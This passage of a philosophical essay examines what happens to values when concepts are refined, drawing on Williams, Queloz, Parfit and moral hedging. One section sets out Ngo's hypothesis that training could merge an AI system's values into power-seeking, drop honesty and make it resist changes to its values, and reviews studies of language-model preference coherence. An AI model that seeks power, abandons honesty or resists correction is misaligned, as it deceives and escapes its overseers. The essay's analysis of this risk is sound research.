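The nearest counterpart may also be unclear. If people had valued both the heat of a fire and the "heat" of a chilli, they would have to value two unrelated things or lose interest in one of them. In other cases, people shouldn't look for the nearest counterpart at all. People once thought heat was a fluid called caloric. Someone who had decided to value caloric shouldn't start valuing electricity just because it flows in a similar way. Yudkowsky would have him go back to his original feelings about warmth and start from there. He gives similar advice to someone who thought that goodness was whatever God commands and then lost her faith. She should return to her sense of right and wrong rather than search for the closest thing to a god.

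This advice raises the question of how far back to go. Yudkowsky notes that Christian theology helped convince people that slavery was wrong, partly through the belief that God had created all souls equal. An atheist who discarded every moral belief with a factual mistake in its history might lose her belief in equal rights, but if she kept every moral theory she could somehow restate, she might keep cruel ones too. Yudkowsky sets out arguments on both sides and leaves the question open.

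### Ngo's claim about trained systems

In de Blanc's procedure, programmers choose how to translate a goal, but training could also change a machine's values without anyone choosing the result. In *Value systematization*, Ngo suggests that advanced systems will first learn a mixture of values from whatever earns reward. Some would be values people want, such as obedience and honesty, while others might be curiosity, gaining access to more tools, or appearing trustworthy. At first these values would limit one another, because an action such as seizing power would conflict with many of them.

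Ngo worries that training will merge an artificial agent's values, as people sometimes merge their own moral values. Curiosity, access to tools and a habit of stockpiling resources might become a single aim of gaining power over the world. Obedience and human morality might become an aim of doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. Ngo accepts that some mergers could be helpful. He expects pressure towards merging because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions that apply widely, and because developers often add penalties for complexity. However, training usually changes a network's values only slowly, which would work against merging.

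Ngo thinks that when training merges several of a system's values into one broad value, it might then discard a value left out of the merger, because that value has become disproportionately complex. Suppose a system has five values that each take 10 units of information to represent, and training replaces four of them with one broad value that takes 12. The total falls from 50 units to 22, and the fifth value's share rises from 20% to about 45%. If training then discards the fifth value, and that value is honesty, the system would lose something people wanted it to have. But dropping honesty would save 10 units both before and after the merger, so the argument works only if training responds to a value's share of the total, which Ngo doesn't show.

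Yudkowsky has described a more extreme result, a machine that cares only about making some tiny molecular pattern. Ngo doubts that simplification will go so far. A system with more ordinary values would regard the pattern as alien and might resist the change, though this matters only if it can influence its own training. Neural networks also have far more room than human brains, so they have less need to save space. How simple a value is also depends on the concepts a system already uses. Even a superintelligent machine would probably have high-level concepts such as intelligence and power, so a value like "gain power" could be simple for it and much closer to what it valued before. "Human flourishing" might be nearly as simple. This last point is a good reason to doubt the molecular pattern, but it does little to ease the worry that a machine would seek power.

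### Whether larger models have more coherent preferences

In 2023 Ngo knew of no AI system that had clearly merged even its *beliefs* in this way. Researchers have since measured the preferences of language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a utility scale to each model's choices. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

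P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

The scales predicted larger models' choices more accurately. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Larger models' utilities resembled each other more closely, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their strong preferences had reversed. This looks like Ngo's conservatism, although Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that current models resist having their values changed.

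None of this shows that larger models have fewer values. A person could rank 500 outcomes without a cycle whether they considered only pleasure or weighed twenty separate concerns. The absence of cycles suggests that a model's preferences have become more definite, which is only part of what Ngo predicted.

Critics also doubt that the preferences are as coherent as they look, because small changes in wording can have large effects. In Mazeika and colleagues' format, GPT-4o appeared to value one atheist's life as much as 5.9 Christian lives. When a critic reworded the options to state who would die as well as who would be saved, the figure fell to 1.4.

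Some models also tend to pick whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the frequency of cycles across 20 models, using material from the question-and-answer site Quora. Without the models that strongly favoured one position, the correlation was −0.60, and a rank-based version was no longer statistically significant. On GDPval, a set of professional tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which was also not significant. The researchers prefer the full results because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is fair as a measure of consistency, but a model that stops favouring the first option hasn't necessarily acquired better organized values.

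*Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Over 100 series of such variations, models were less coherent than earlier work had suggested. Letting a model reason before answering seemed to matter more than its size. The smallest model scored 58.2% with reasoning switched on, while a larger model scored 54.1% and a still larger one 41.3% with it switched off.

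A consistent ranking may also have little effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility scales to seven models and used them to predict held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese texts. They told the models that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

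The models could have done better work, because when the researchers urged them to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. Models also did worse when success would fund something plainly harmful. So the promised outcome could affect their work, but their own rankings made no detectable difference. Mazeika and colleagues had found that the largest models named their highest-ranked option in over 60% of open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. But those questions still ask for a choice, whereas an essay tests whether the preference motivates anything else. If a woman said she cared most about saving lives but worked no harder when lives depended on it, her friends would doubt her.

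The preferences might not last through a long conversation, either. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites evidence that the characters models adopt drift over extended interactions. It also notes that developers now train models to behave the same way when only an irrelevant detail of the prompt changes. If future models are more coherent, this training may be the reason, rather than the merging that Ngo described. To test his claim directly, researchers could follow one model through training and check whether it stops treating honesty as important in itself and begins to lie whenever a lie would serve some broader aim.

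## The cases compared, and the tests they suggest

In each of the eight cases, someone makes a concept more exact or learns more about what it refers to, and a value that people attached to the old concept no longer clearly applies.

| Concept that people refined | Value at risk | Why it is at risk | How the matter stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is good | Honesty, justice and knowledge for their own sake | Monists merge them into welfare | Open. Monism is most plausible when "welfare" is broad, and then it simplifies little |
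| Wrongful harm | The extra weight people give to not doing harm | No deeper principle explains it | Most people keep it, and critics haven't shown that it comes from a bias |
| Impurity | Purity for its own sake | Critics say that disgust produces it | Many people no longer apply it to sex. Respect replaces it well for corpses, less well for sacred places |
| Personal identity | Special concern for one's own future | The lasting self it seemed to be about may not exist | Parfit could refute neither those who give it up nor those who transfer it. Nearly everyone still feels it |
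| Moral responsibility | Deserved punishment | It presupposes a free will that people may lack | Disputed. Quarantine keeps most of what people want from punishment, but not suffering for its own sake |
| Medical need | Saving people from death | Oregon's formula left it out | Officials restored it by ranking categories, and the state is now returning to medical necessity |
| A better population | One of four convictions | The convictions contradict one another | At least one has to go, and philosophers disagree about which |
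| The objects in a machine's ontology | The goal its designers intended | It may have no counterpart in a new ontology | Nobody has a general method of translation |

The cases leave people different amounts of choice. Someone who understands the mere addition paradox has to give something up, whereas someone who hears the case for hedonism can go on valuing honesty. Oregon's officials tried out a refined concept, saw what it left out and restored what was missing, but few people can try out the loss of a value before deciding whether to give it up.

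These debates have mostly been about truth, including whether a value depends on a false belief, or about the fit between judgments and principles, which the formal model expresses as a score. When neither settles the matter, a person can ask the more practical questions of what the old concept does for the people who use it and whether she could return to the value if giving it up proved to be a mistake.

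### Too many ethical ideas or too few

The English philosopher Bernard Williams distrusted attempts to simplify ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), he thought moral theorists typically assume that people have too many ethical ideas, some of which may be mere prejudices. He believed the real problem was having too few, and that "we need to cherish as many as we can".

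The encyclopedia gives an example of what people lose when they have too few ideas. A ship's officer beats drowning people away from an overcrowded lifeboat with an oar, saving as many lives as anyone could have. The memory torments him afterwards. A utilitarian can tell him that he did the right thing, but if that is all there is to say, his anguish is irrational. Williams added the idea of agent-regret, which is regret that *I* did something and not just that it happened. A utilitarian could reply that we should want ships' officers to feel such regret. But the officer's anguish is about the people he hit, and it would make just as much sense if he were dying and would never command a boat again.

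This shows that a small set of ideas can misdescribe a situation, but not which ideas are worth keeping. Williams did not want to keep them all. In 1979 he chaired a British government committee on obscenity that followed Mill, concluding that restrictions were out of place where nobody could reasonably expect harm. He also gave chastity as an example of a concept that modern societies had given up or drifted away from.

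Williams was especially interested in thick concepts, such as brutality and gratitude. People who share such a concept can have ethical knowledge. If everyone in a village agrees on what counts as chaste behaviour, a villager can know that her cousin is chaste, much as she can know that he is punctual. Williams claimed that reflection can destroy such knowledge. This puzzled his critics, since people don't normally lose knowledge by thinking harder.

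Queloz (2025), in *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, explains the claim by distinguishing two ways of using a concept. An engaged user treats it as a source of reasons and has the feelings that go with it. A disengaged user can apply the concept correctly but doesn't live by it. For example, when Oscar Wilde was asked at his trial about a supposedly blasphemous story, he could have replied that it was blasphemous, if one insisted on those terms, but that nobody should think about art in those terms. A villager who stops living by the concept of chastity is in the same position. What she knew about her cousin hasn't become false, but she no longer counts it among the things she knows.

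Queloz argues that people lose confidence in a concept when they know of alternatives and can see no independent reason to prefer their own. He retells a story from Herodotus about King Darius of Persia, who asked some Greeks how much money it would take for them to eat their dead fathers. They refused at any price. Darius then asked the Callatiae, who did eat their dead fathers, how much it would take for them to burn the bodies, and they begged him not to speak of such a thing. A Greek who heard both answers might start to question his own horror, although nobody had shown that it came from a bias or a false belief.

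Williams regretted few particular losses of this kind, but he thought that nothing better than confidence could support the concepts that remain. They have survived reflection only in the sense that nobody has found a reason to drop them. Johnston's defence of ordinary concern for survival had the same weakness. Queloz thinks people can go further and *know* that a concept is right for them in their circumstances. He also points out that losing a concept can be progress. A young man who outgrows an insulting slang word may once have known exactly whom it applied to, and he is better off without that knowledge.

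### Working out who needs a concept

Strawson said that a choice to keep or give up resentment would depend on the gains and losses to human life. Queloz turns a similar thought into a method for assessing concepts one at a time.

A person begins by standing back from one of her own concepts, as an anthropologist would from somebody else's, and working out who would need it. She considers what those people care about, what they can and can't do, and what situation they are in, which Queloz calls their concerns, capacities and circumstances. People need the concept of poison, for example, because they want to stay well, can't tolerate every substance but can warn each other, and live among things that might make them ill. If one of the three is unclear, she can hold the other two fixed and look for what would complete the explanation of why people need the concept.

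She then checks the explanation by asking whether these conditions hold for her here and now, whether the concept would really help people in those conditions, and whether, after thinking about the concern behind it, she wants people to satisfy that concern.

Queloz works through the example of honour. A herdsman wants to keep his cattle, can't watch them all the time, and lives where there are no reliable courts or police. If he is known to avenge even a small theft as an insult to his honour, thieves will leave him alone. This may help to explain why honour mattered so much in the American South in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, where much of the wealth was in cattle and the law was weak. It is reasonable to want to keep one's property, and the concept probably deterred thieves, though a long feud could harm a family more than losing the cattle would. But someone whose savings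 are in a bank no longer lives under these conditions, so she doesn't need honour to protect her property, although she may need it for other purposes.

The result so far is only one reason for or against using the concept. She still has to weigh it against her other concerns and look for a replacement that might work better. For instance, if honour also made people keep their word, she would want to know whether contracts and ordinary honesty now do that well enough.

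She wouldn't have reached this conclusion about honour by checking the concept for truth or fit, because it involves no obvious factual mistake and needn't contradict anything else she believes. The concept is less useful now because one of the situations it suited no longer exists.

The method can also favour an untidy concept over a neat one. The US Congress replaced an exact definition of disability with a vaguer one so that the officials handling claims could do justice to cases that the exact definition ruled out. Bernardo Zacka did fieldwork in a welfare agency whose staff had no time to apply a theory of justice to each client. He found that they could manage well by asking whether a client had a "situation", which needed prompt attention, "issues", which called for patience, or an "attitude", which excused nothing. Oregon's commissioners also did better with rough categories than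 with their formula.

Conflict between concepts isn't always a fault either. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to define liberty so that it wouldn't conflict with equality. Williams objected that people would still care about doing as they please, whatever the definition. Queloz agrees, and adds that if a law restricts people's freedom for the sake of equality, they are worse off without a word for what they have given up. The same objection could apply to a hedonist who redefines honesty as a means to pleasure. If people still mind a harmless lie, the new definition only makes it harder for them to say so.

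### Concepts that help people do wrong

One objection is that people can need a concept for bad purposes, as Kagan's slaveholder had a use for a rule based on skin colour. Queloz deals with such cases mainly through the last of the three checks. A political party that cares only about winning needs a way of drawing electoral boundaries that favours its own voters. Anyone who also cares about fair elections needs a different method, and can reject the party's method because the concern behind it is only to win.

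But the slaveholder may think carefully about his concern for his own wealth and comfort and find nothing wrong with it. Queloz accepts that a concept can be right for some people and wrong for others, depending on their needs, but adds that we can still condemn them. We can say that the slaveholder cares about the wrong things, without pretending that he is confused. The method makes the disagreement clearer but doesn't resolve it. The people with the strongest interest in a cruel concept may well be the ones who go on endorsing the concern behind it, so anyone who uses the method also needs moral judgments about which concerns are acceptable.

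Sometimes the conflict is within one person. Queloz imagines a gay man in a violently homophobic society where everyone judges men by whether they are "real men". He wants to be himself but also to be safe, and to be safe he has to know what his neighbours expect of a real man. He might follow the concept only where his safety depends on it and refuse to let it shape how he sees himself. This resembles what Pinder calls partial explication. It also shows that a person can have good reason to use a concept even after he stops caring, for its own sake, about what it describes.

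Another worry is that the method makes right and wrong depend on what is useful. Queloz replies with a story about Abraham Lincoln, who asked how many legs a dog would have if people counted its tail as a leg. The answer was four, because calling a tail a leg doesn't make it one. Similarly, murder would still be wrong in a society that had no use for the concept of murder. People may keep the concept because they need it, but they condemn a murderer for what he did to his victim.

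This reply is convincing for murder, where nobody doubts that murders occur. It is less convincing when people dispute whether a concept applies to anything. If free-will sceptics are right, nobody deserves to suffer, in the basic sense of "deserve", even if it is useful to say that people do. Needing the concept would then be a reason to build a replacement that serves the same purpose, as Vargas tries to do, but not a reason to believe that the original applies to anyone.

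### Whether one can go back

Someone who stops caring about liberty won't feel the loss when a law restricts it. Queloz argues that this makes the loss greater, because the person has also lost the ability to notice it. Giving up a value by mistake is also harder to correct, because the person may no longer care enough to miss it. Dai's rule of doing nothing irreversible would guard against this.

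A simple calculation shows how much can depend on being able to reverse a decision. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 70% chance that one of her values is a mistake. She loses 1 unit for each year she lives by a mistaken value or without a genuine one. She has forty years to live, and in five years she will know whether the value is mistaken.

- If she keeps the value until then, she expects to lose 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 units.
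- If she gives it up now and can never recover it, she expects to lose 0.3 × 40 = 12 units.
- If she gives it up now but can take it up again in five years, she expects to lose 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units.

So she should wait if the change is permanent, even though the value is probably a mistake, and give the value up now if the change is reversible. But if she will never find out whether the value is a mistake, she should give it up now even if the change is permanent, because she would lose 0.7 × 40 = 28 units on average by keeping it all her life.

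For individuals, values may be easier to recover than Dai feared. The effects of the experiments that lowered people's belief in free will faded within the session, and the Tibetan monastics who denied having a lasting self still feared its destruction. Queloz mentions that someone may no longer treat chastity as a reason for doing anything and still feel pangs of guilt about it. If she decides that she was wrong to give up chastity, she could start from that guilt to recover the value.

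A society finds it harder than an individual to return to a value it has given up, because a concept survives only if people keep using it and teach it to their children. Once they stop, later generations can study it but will struggle to live by it. Queloz gives the example of *thumos*, which the ancient Greeks thought and felt with and sometimes spoke to. A modern scholar can learn to tell true claims about *thumos* from false ones, but he won't come to believe that he has been thinking with his own. A society therefore has more reason to be cautious about losing a value than any one of its members would have alone.

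But keeping an old value can also do permanent damage. Parliament took ten years to follow the Wolfenden committee's advice on gay sex. By 1954 the courts were imprisoning over a thousand men a year, and at that rate the delay would have led to about 10,000 prison terms. Parliament could easily have restored the old law if Devlin had been right about the danger to society, but it could not undo the time those men spent in prison. The argument from irreversibility therefore favoured changing the law quickly, even for a legislator who was unsure about the morality of gay sex.

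### Hedging between moral views

A person who has to act before she has made up her mind can hedge. One common proposal is to work out how strong the reasons for an act would be if each moral view were true, which philosophers call its choiceworthiness on that view. She multiplies each figure by her credence in the view, meaning how probable she thinks it is, and adds up the results:

Expected choiceworthiness = Σ (credence in a view × choiceworthiness on that view)

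In Ross's example, keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for A, and breaking it would produce slightly more for B. Suppose the woman who made the promise has a credence of 0.9 in utilitarianism and 0.1 in Ross's view, and that Ross would count breaking the promise as equivalent to losing 100 units.

| Good for B if she breaks the promise | Advantage of breaking it for a utilitarian | Advantage of breaking it for Ross | Expected advantage |
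|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | 1 | −99 | 0.9 − 9.9 = −9 |
| 1,050 | 50 | −50 | 45 − 5 = 40 |

She keeps the promise in the first case, although she is 90% sure that promises have no weight of their own, and breaks it in the second, although Ross would keep it. In effect, she still values promises but gives this one a tenth of the weight it would have if she were certain that Ross was right, so any extra benefit above 10 units justifies breaking it. If she later becomes more confident in Ross's view, she can give promises more weight again.

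The example works because both views measure reasons in units of good. Other views may not share a scale. A follower of Kant might hold that no benefit could justify breaking the promise. If the person deciding counts breaking it as an infinite loss, even the smallest credence in Kant's view rules it out, and she ends up obeying the strictest view she can't rule out instead of hedging.

Population ethics has a less extreme version of the problem. Suppose a government could add a million people at welfare level 50 to a world of ten billion people at level 60. The total would rise by 50 million, and the average would fall by about 0.001. If an official puts these figures directly into the formula, a credence of 1% in the total view outweighs a credence of 99% in the average view, only because totals are larger numbers than averages.

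She could rescale the views so that the best and worst options are always 1 unit apart. But then, whenever there are only two options, the view she thinks more probable wins. The woman in the first example would break her promise for a single extra unit of good, although a utilitarian would think almost nothing was at stake. I don't think either way of comparing the views is acceptable. A person who uses the formula should at least check whether her answer changes with the scale.

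Hedging is also harder for an anti-realist, who has to explain what her credence of 0.9 is a credence in. But she can still be unsure which values she would endorse after more thought, and that uncertainty gives her a reason to avoid permanent changes even if she can't calculate how much to hedge.

### Deserved punishment

If Pereboom's argument convinces someone, she should give up the idea of deserved punishment on grounds of truth. But keeping it may fit better with her other beliefs, since she may be surer that Oskar Gröning, the former Auschwitz guard, deserved prison than of any step in the argument about Professor Plum. She can then run the argument backwards, as McKenna does, with little change to her other beliefs.

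To apply Queloz's method, she has to find out what people need desert for. One plausible answer is that they want the state to leave the innocent alone and not to punish the guilty too harshly. Because officials can lock people up but can't reliably predict crimes, people need a concept that ties punishment to what somebody has done. Desert meets this need, but Hart's rule that the state may punish only those who choose to break the law meets much of it too. Protecting the innocent and limiting punishment don't require anyone to think that an offender's suffering is good in itself.

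Perhaps people also need the concept of desert because they want to see wrongdoers suffer. If so, someone refining the concept has to decide whether she endorses that desire, and retributivists and sceptics will answer differently. If victims mainly want others to recognize the wrong, a public trial may be enough.

Asking which mistakes can be undone favours a compromise. Legislators can lengthen sentences again if they become convinced that people have free will, but they can't return the years that prisoners have already served. So anyone unsure whether people have free will has reason to oppose any part of a sentence that only desert could justify, and equally good reason to keep the rules that protect innocent people from detention, since wrongly dropping those rules would also take years of people's lives. Gröning's case is awkward because waiting can't be undone either. He was 94, and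 if he did deserve prison, a court that waited for philosophers to agree about free will would never have sentenced him.

### A journey by teletransporter

The tests disagree in a different way about concern for survival. Suppose a woman can reach Mars in two years by ship, or in an hour by Parfit's machine, which destroys her body and builds a replica on Mars. If Parfit is right, the replica will have everything that matters in survival, and she has no reason to take the ship. The test of fit is inconclusive here, because Parfit's principle explains the division case well but contradicts many people's firm conviction that a replica would be somebody else.

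Ordinary concern for oneself meets people's needs very well at present. Each person has one body to look after and many years to plan for, and nobody else is likely to do it for her. The person who will have her memories and intentions tomorrow is always the person who will have her body, so she doesn't need separate concepts of identity and psychological connection. If teletransporters became common, this would no longer be true, and people would have to decide who inherits a traveller's debts and marriage. They might well need a concept closer to Parfit's. The test of need therefore favours keeping the old concern now and revising it later, even if Parfit's argument is just as good today as it will be then.

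A trip through the machine can't be reversed. If Parfit is wrong, the woman dies, and her replica tells everyone that the trip was pleasant. The replica would say the same if Parfit were right, so the woman can't find out whether he is right by waiting for other travellers' reports. She can hedge by taking the ship. Suppose she is 90% sure of Parfit's view, expects to live another forty years, and would count two years on the ship as wasted. She would then lose an average of 0.1 × 40 = 4 years by using the machine, twice as many as by taking the ship. The machine would be the better choice only if she were more than 95% sure. She can still find Parfit's view consoling during the voyage, since she can change her mind about that whenever she likes.
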